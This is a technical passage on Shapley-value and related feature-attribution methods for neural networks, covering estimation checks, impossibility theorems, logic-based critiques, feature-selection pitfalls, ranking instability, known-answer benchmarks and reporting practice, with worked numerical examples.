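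A quick way to check which game a piece of software computes is to duplicate a real feature and have the network ignore the copy. The baseline and marginal games give the copy a value of zero, while the conditional game gives both columns the same value. To check for sampling error, we can instead feed the network the average of the two columns. This makes them interchangeable, so any gap between their values is sampling error unless it persists with more samples. A persistent gap suggests that the method depends on the order of the columns or, like Deep SHAP, on how the network groups its calculations.

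We should also repeat the whole estimate with different random seeds. *Improving KernelSHAP* shows that the variance of its unbiased estimator is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples should halve the spread between seeds. If the spread is larger than the difference between two features, we can't yet rank them. If the spread stops shrinking as we add samples, something other than the choice of coalitions is random, most likely the reference inputs. Varying the coalitions and the reference inputs separately helps, because values computed against the same 50 reference inputs can be stable across seeds but change with another 50. For Sobol indices, a first-order estimate that stays above the total index as n grows means that the features are dependent or that the code has mixed the wrong columns.

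The final check is to repeat the estimate with a second baseline. Differences within the spread between seeds are noise, but larger ones arise because the two baselines define different games, and more samples will not remove them. If the value of an important feature changes sign, the attribution depends on what the user means by "absent", and the user should report the baseline along with the values or choose one that matches the comparison they want to make.

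## Judging whether an attribution answers the question asked

An exact Shapley value can still mislead a user who takes it as the answer to a different question. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ with independent ±1 features, feature 2 has a Shapley value of zero at (1, 1, −1), yet flipping x₂ to −1 raises the output from 1 to 3. The zero therefore doesn't mean that x₂ is irrelevant to this prediction.

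| Feature | Shapley value | Output after flipping the feature | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 | +2 |
| x₃ | −1 | 5 | +4 |

Feature 2's Shapley value is zero because its contributions with and without feature 3 cancel. Only the contribution with feature 3 present matters for flipping feature 2, because x₃ keeps its value. A user interested in flips could look at the full effects instead, or run the network on the flipped input.

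Permutation sampling computes the marginal contributions anyway, so software could report their spread along with their average. A wide spread around zero would indicate that effects are cancelling. The spread would miss some cancellation, because each contribution in the marginal game is already an average over many reference inputs.

### A theorem about behaviour near the input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such failures affect a whole class of methods. They study how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance from its value in x and the others stay fixed. Two common tasks depend on knowing this. In algorithmic recourse, a person such as a loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would lead to a better outcome. In spurious-feature detection, an engineer wants to know whether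 the network responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" is the efficiency axiom, with f(x) compared to the average output over a baseline distribution. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. It concerns only models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), and requires feature j to receive what it would receive if fⱼ were the whole model. Marginal and baseline Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients wherever its integral is well behaved. For these models, the two conditions together give

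φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline distribution

The baseline values can lie far from x, so we can leave a model unchanged near x and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value we choose. Suppose there is one feature, with x = 0 and a baseline of 3, and the user asks what the model does between −1 and 1. We can change the attribution by changing the model's output at 3, without affecting what it does in the range the user asked about.

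| Behaviour between −1 and 1 | A model with attribution 0 | A model with attribution 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output rises | x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) | x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) |
| Output is constant | 0 | −2.5·ReLU(x − 1) |
| Output falls | −x + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) | −x − ReLU(x − 1) |

The attribution is f(0) − f(3). Every model in the table has f(0) = 0. The ReLU term is zero up to x = 1 and sets f(3) to 0 or −5, so the attribution is 0 or 5. The user cannot tell from either value whether the output rises, falls or stays constant near x.

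The proof assumes that the feature can take every value in the neighbourhood of x, and that the baseline distribution has some chance of producing a value outside it. It also assumes that the model class includes functions like those in the table, which behave in any chosen way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

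Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a user assumes that the output rises near x unless the attribution persuades them that it falls. The test's specificity is the probability that they keep the assumption when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when the output falls, each for the worst model of its kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

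A rising model and a falling model can have the same attribution. The user sees the same number for both, so they reject the assumption with the same probability h. The specificity is then at most 1 − h and the sensitivity at most h. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects at random with probability h achieves exactly these values.

### What the theorem covers

Some later papers overstate this result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But Shapley values have both properties, which is why the theorem applies to them. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem concerns only what complete and linear methods reveal about the model near x. It does not cover conditional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect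 a similar result for those but leave the proof to later work.

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood of x. How small depends on the model, because two models can both be flat at x while one starts to increase just beyond it. But the proposition in the paper is worded as if one size worked for a whole class of models.

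Users may also need less than a worst-case guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about averages. They consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models if the average of xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1.

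The proof also assumes that x averages zero over the baseline distribution, a condition missing from the statement. Suppose n = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, as it is for 31% of the models. But a baseline close to x makes the attribution behave much like a slope. If the baseline is always 0.9, for example, the attribution is 0.19a − 0.1, and the signs differ for less than 1% of the models.

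### Experiments on trained networks

Training might produce networks whose attributions are more informative than the theorem guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three image data sets and five tabular ones, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and picked 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the networks' outputs. For images, they did this for ten sampled pixels.

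The researchers determined the true answers from these outputs. For recourse, the question was whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied by more than a threshold, set at the 80th percentile of the variation on 100 other examples. They then predicted the recourse answers from the signed attributions and the spurious-feature answers from the attributions' absolute values, using 40 cut-offs.

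SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better, though not reliably: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

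The recourse experiment puts SHAP at a disadvantage that has little to do with the theorem. In a linear model, a marginal Shapley value has the same sign as the slope only when the feature is above its average. A user could recover the slope exactly by dividing the value by the feature's difference from its average, but the experiment used the raw attribution, so SHAP would have done badly even on linear models. This may also partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline, which is the average in the rescaled tabular data, than with each feature's minimum. No feature is below its minimum, so the signs cannot flip in this way.

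The experiment is still a fair test of how people use these methods, since Bilodeau and colleagues cite published studies in which researchers interpret attributions the same way. The image results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values, because the software estimated them by blocking out groups of pixels. The theorem does not depend on these details of the experiment, because it covers any way of combining the attribution with x and the baseline.

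### Attributions as shares of a gap

One reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that Shapley values are meant to divide the gap between a prediction and a reference among the inputs, not to describe the model's behaviour near x. The model −x + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) is falling at x = 0, but an attribution of 0 is correct there because the output equals the output at the baseline of 3, so there is no gap to divide.

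This is a good defence of the method but not of how people often use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. As with x₂, a value of zero can also result from effects that cancel. One would have to recalculate the hazard ratio without a criterion to find out what happens when a trial drops it and keeps the rest.

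For a neural network, this kind of direct check often takes little compute. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and we want to detect any change of at least ε within a range of width δ. An output that moves by ε must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least ε/L long, so a random query in the range finds a difference with probability at least ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this probability is at least 1/5, so 20 random queries detect the change at least about 99% of the time. If the feature has no effect in that range, the test never gives a false alarm.

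The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can move together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an equally large effect from a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires an upper bound on L, and a tight bound is hard to calculate for a large network. Without an upper bound, a user can still run the queries, but finding no change doesn't prove there is none.

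### Features that a prediction does not need

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticises Shapley values from the standpoint of logic. It defines an explanation as a set of features that, when fixed at their values in x, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature loses the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

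*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a function of four binary features. The function outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set does, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

To find feature 4's Shapley value, we assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. When feature 4 is absent from a coalition, x₄ is 1 only half of the time, which halves the average output. Adding feature 4 therefore raises the average output by half of the new average.

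| How many of features 1 to 3 are present | Average output with feature 4 present | Contribution of feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4 in the Shapley formula, so feature 4 receives 11/64, or about 0.17. The attributions must sum to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each of the other three features. Feature 4 therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

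Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute attribution than a relevant one on at least one of the 16 inputs, but this happened for only 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute attribution, as in the example, on at least one input for 1.9% of the functions, and in 0.16% of the pairs.

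*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions also exist for larger numbers of features. Its lower bounds on the number of these functions are a vanishing fraction of all functions, so the proof does not show how common the problem is in large models. For irrelevant features with nonzero Shapley values, for example, the bound is roughly the square root of the total number of functions. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023, and the reviews are public. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

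The Shapley values in the example are correct for what they measure. The model uses feature 4, because setting x₄ to 0 changes the output whenever exactly two of the others are 1. The sign is positive because learning that x₄ = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the argument about signs and reply, correctly, that feature 4 is not needed to change this prediction either. But their reply concerns what would change the output at this input, while the Shapley value measures a departure from the average over all inputs.

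We can reconcile the two approaches by changing the game. Let v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. In the example, this is the unanimity game for features 1, 2 and 3, so each of them receives 1/3 and feature 4 receives 0. In general, a feature has a positive Shapley value in this game exactly when it is relevant. If it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, it contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that set. Conversely, if adding it makes a coalition sufficient, every minimal sufficient set inside the enlarged coalition contains it.

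Huang and Marques-Silva first proposed fixing the failures with a score based on listing all the minimal sets. In 2024, *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, by Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, traced the failures to the choice of game and proposed new games. Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier conclusion that Shapley values themselves are flawed was therefore too broad.

Guaranteeing that a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's prediction takes a lot of computation, because it means checking that no setting of the other features changes the prediction. The guarantee can also be uninformative. Small changes to many pixels can often change an image classifier's answer, so a set that guarantees the answer may have to include most of the image. If the user only needs the prediction to hold on realistic inputs, sampling the other features from real data is more practical, though it gives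 a probability instead of a guarantee.

### Additive scores and what people expect

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticize both the mathematics of these explanations and their usefulness to people. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the paper's examples as simple models whose exact SHAP values conflict with human intuition.

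Someone who reads equal Shapley values as equal influence can be badly wrong about what a small change would do. Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. At (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. But raising x₂ by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising x₁ by 0.1 increases it by only 1%.

An attribution may not answer a user's question even when the user understands the calculation. A person refused a loan usually wants to know what would have led to approval. If they learn that income accounts for −0.2 of the difference from the average applicant, they still don't know how much more income they would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

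Shapley values are also a poor fit for feature selection. Fryer and colleagues argued in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) that the axioms can work against choosing a small set of useful features. Suppose we want to predict 2a + b, where a and b are independent with variance 1. Features 1 and 2 are both copies of a, and feature 3 equals b. The total variance is 5, and the Shapley effects are 2, 2 and 1. Keeping the two highest-scoring features would give us two copies of a and explain a variance of 4, while keeping features 1 and 3 would explain all 5.

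Copies can also make a useful feature look weak. If the target is 2a + 1.5b and we have three copies of a, each copy has a Shapley effect of 4/3 and b has 2.25. A user who can keep only one feature would choose b by these values, although a explains a variance of 4. This happens because symmetry and efficiency make identical features share the credit. It is safer to train a model on each candidate set of features and compare their errors on new data.

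### Rankings across equally good models

A feature ranking can be correct for one network but change when someone retrains that network. Caraker and colleagues claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's global attribution is larger for j than for k. A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class. A complete ranking orders every pair of features; the term does not refer here to attributions adding up.

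The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which holds when, for every pair of features in a correlated group, one model in the class gives the first feature a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. A complete and stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise, and correlation between features does not by itself make that premise true of good models. Suppose the target is x₁ plus noise, and x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A linear model that gives x₂ at least as much weight as x₁ has a mean squared error at least 0.05 above the minimum. With enough data, training will avoid such models, so the accurate ones will all give x₁ more weight.

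The premise holds when the data are symmetric in two features, including in their relation to the target. Swapping the two features in any model then gives an equally accurate model with their attributions swapped. Caraker and colleagues also state a version for any positive correlation, if the training algorithm treats all columns the same way. Their proof implicitly assumes symmetric data as well, and the example of x₁ plus noise shows that the claim can fail without that symmetry.

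*The Attribution Impossibility* is by three independent researchers. Its May 2026 version names no journal or conference, so it is best treated as an unreviewed preprint. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premise, but the check can't establish whether the premise holds for a given set of trained networks.

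The practical concern is still reasonable, since Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values and reporting a tie where the models disagree on the order. The result describes what the training procedure tends to learn, but it does not explain a deployed network, which may rely entirely on one of two tied features. A lender that used a single network to refuse an application has to explain that network, even if retraining would have produced a different one.

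### Tests with known answers

One way to compare attribution methods is to plant a signal in the data, train a network on that data and check whether each method finds the signal. This test assumes that the network learned to use only the planted signal. *AttributionLab* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the assumption by setting the network's weights by hand.

We can do the same with the running example. For features equal to ±1, the network

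2x₁ + x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₂ + x₃) + 2·ReLU(−x₂ − x₃) − 2

gives exactly the same outputs as 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃. Any software that claims to compute marginal Shapley values should return 2, 2 and 1 at (1, 1, 1) when the references are the eight possible inputs, each used once.

Even here, the right answer depends on what the method measures. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 2, 2 and 1 for the formula but 2, 3 and 2 for the network. The two functions agree on all eight inputs but differ at fractional values and at the baseline, where the formula gives 0 and the network gives −2. Neither attribution is a mistake, so a benchmark that counted one of them as wrong would test agreement with its own definition, as in Janzing and colleagues' experiments with linear models.

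### Matching the question to a measure

| Question | Suitable measure or query |
| --- | --- |
| How does each feature share in the gap between this prediction and a reference? | Baseline or marginal Shapley values, or Integrated Gradients |
| What would the output be if this feature had another value? | Run the network with that value |
| Does the network respond to this feature anywhere in the data? | Change it on many inputs and record the largest change in output |
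| What does this feature reveal about the prediction, used or not? | Conditional Shapley values |
| Which features are enough to keep this prediction? | Fix them and vary the others |
| What could this person change to get another outcome? | Search over changes the person can make, and run the network on each |
| Which features explain the spread of the outputs? | Sobol indices or Shapley effects |
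| Which features should we keep when retraining? | Train on candidate sets and compare errors on new data |

Several of these questions don't need an attribution method. The recourse query also needs causal knowledge if changing one feature would change others, as when a new job changes both income and length of employment. An attribution can shorten a search by suggesting which features to try first, but the evidence comes from running the network.

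For the Shapley and gradient methods in the table, a reader also has to know which version the user computed. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use local attributions. They trace many of the disagreements to five choices that users rarely see:

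1. the value function, which defines what an absent feature is;
2. the reference that the prediction is compared with;
3. the path from the reference to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients;
4. the distribution of perturbed inputs, for methods such as LIME;
5. the conservation rule, for methods that pass credit back through the layers of a network.

A report of a Shapley attribution must state the value function and the reference. It should also state the output and its scale, the units that count as features, the estimator and the number of runs, and the spread between random seeds. It should include results for several retrained networks if it draws conclusions about what networks of this kind learn, and the outputs of the network with a given change if it draws conclusions about what would happen after that change.

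For the running example, a short disclosure could read: "The exact Shapley values of the output f at (1, 1, −1) are 2, 0 and −1. They divide the difference between the output (1) and the average output (0) among the features. Absent features are drawn independently, with +1 and −1 equally likely. Feature 2's value is zero because its effects cancel; flipping it alone raises the output to 3."
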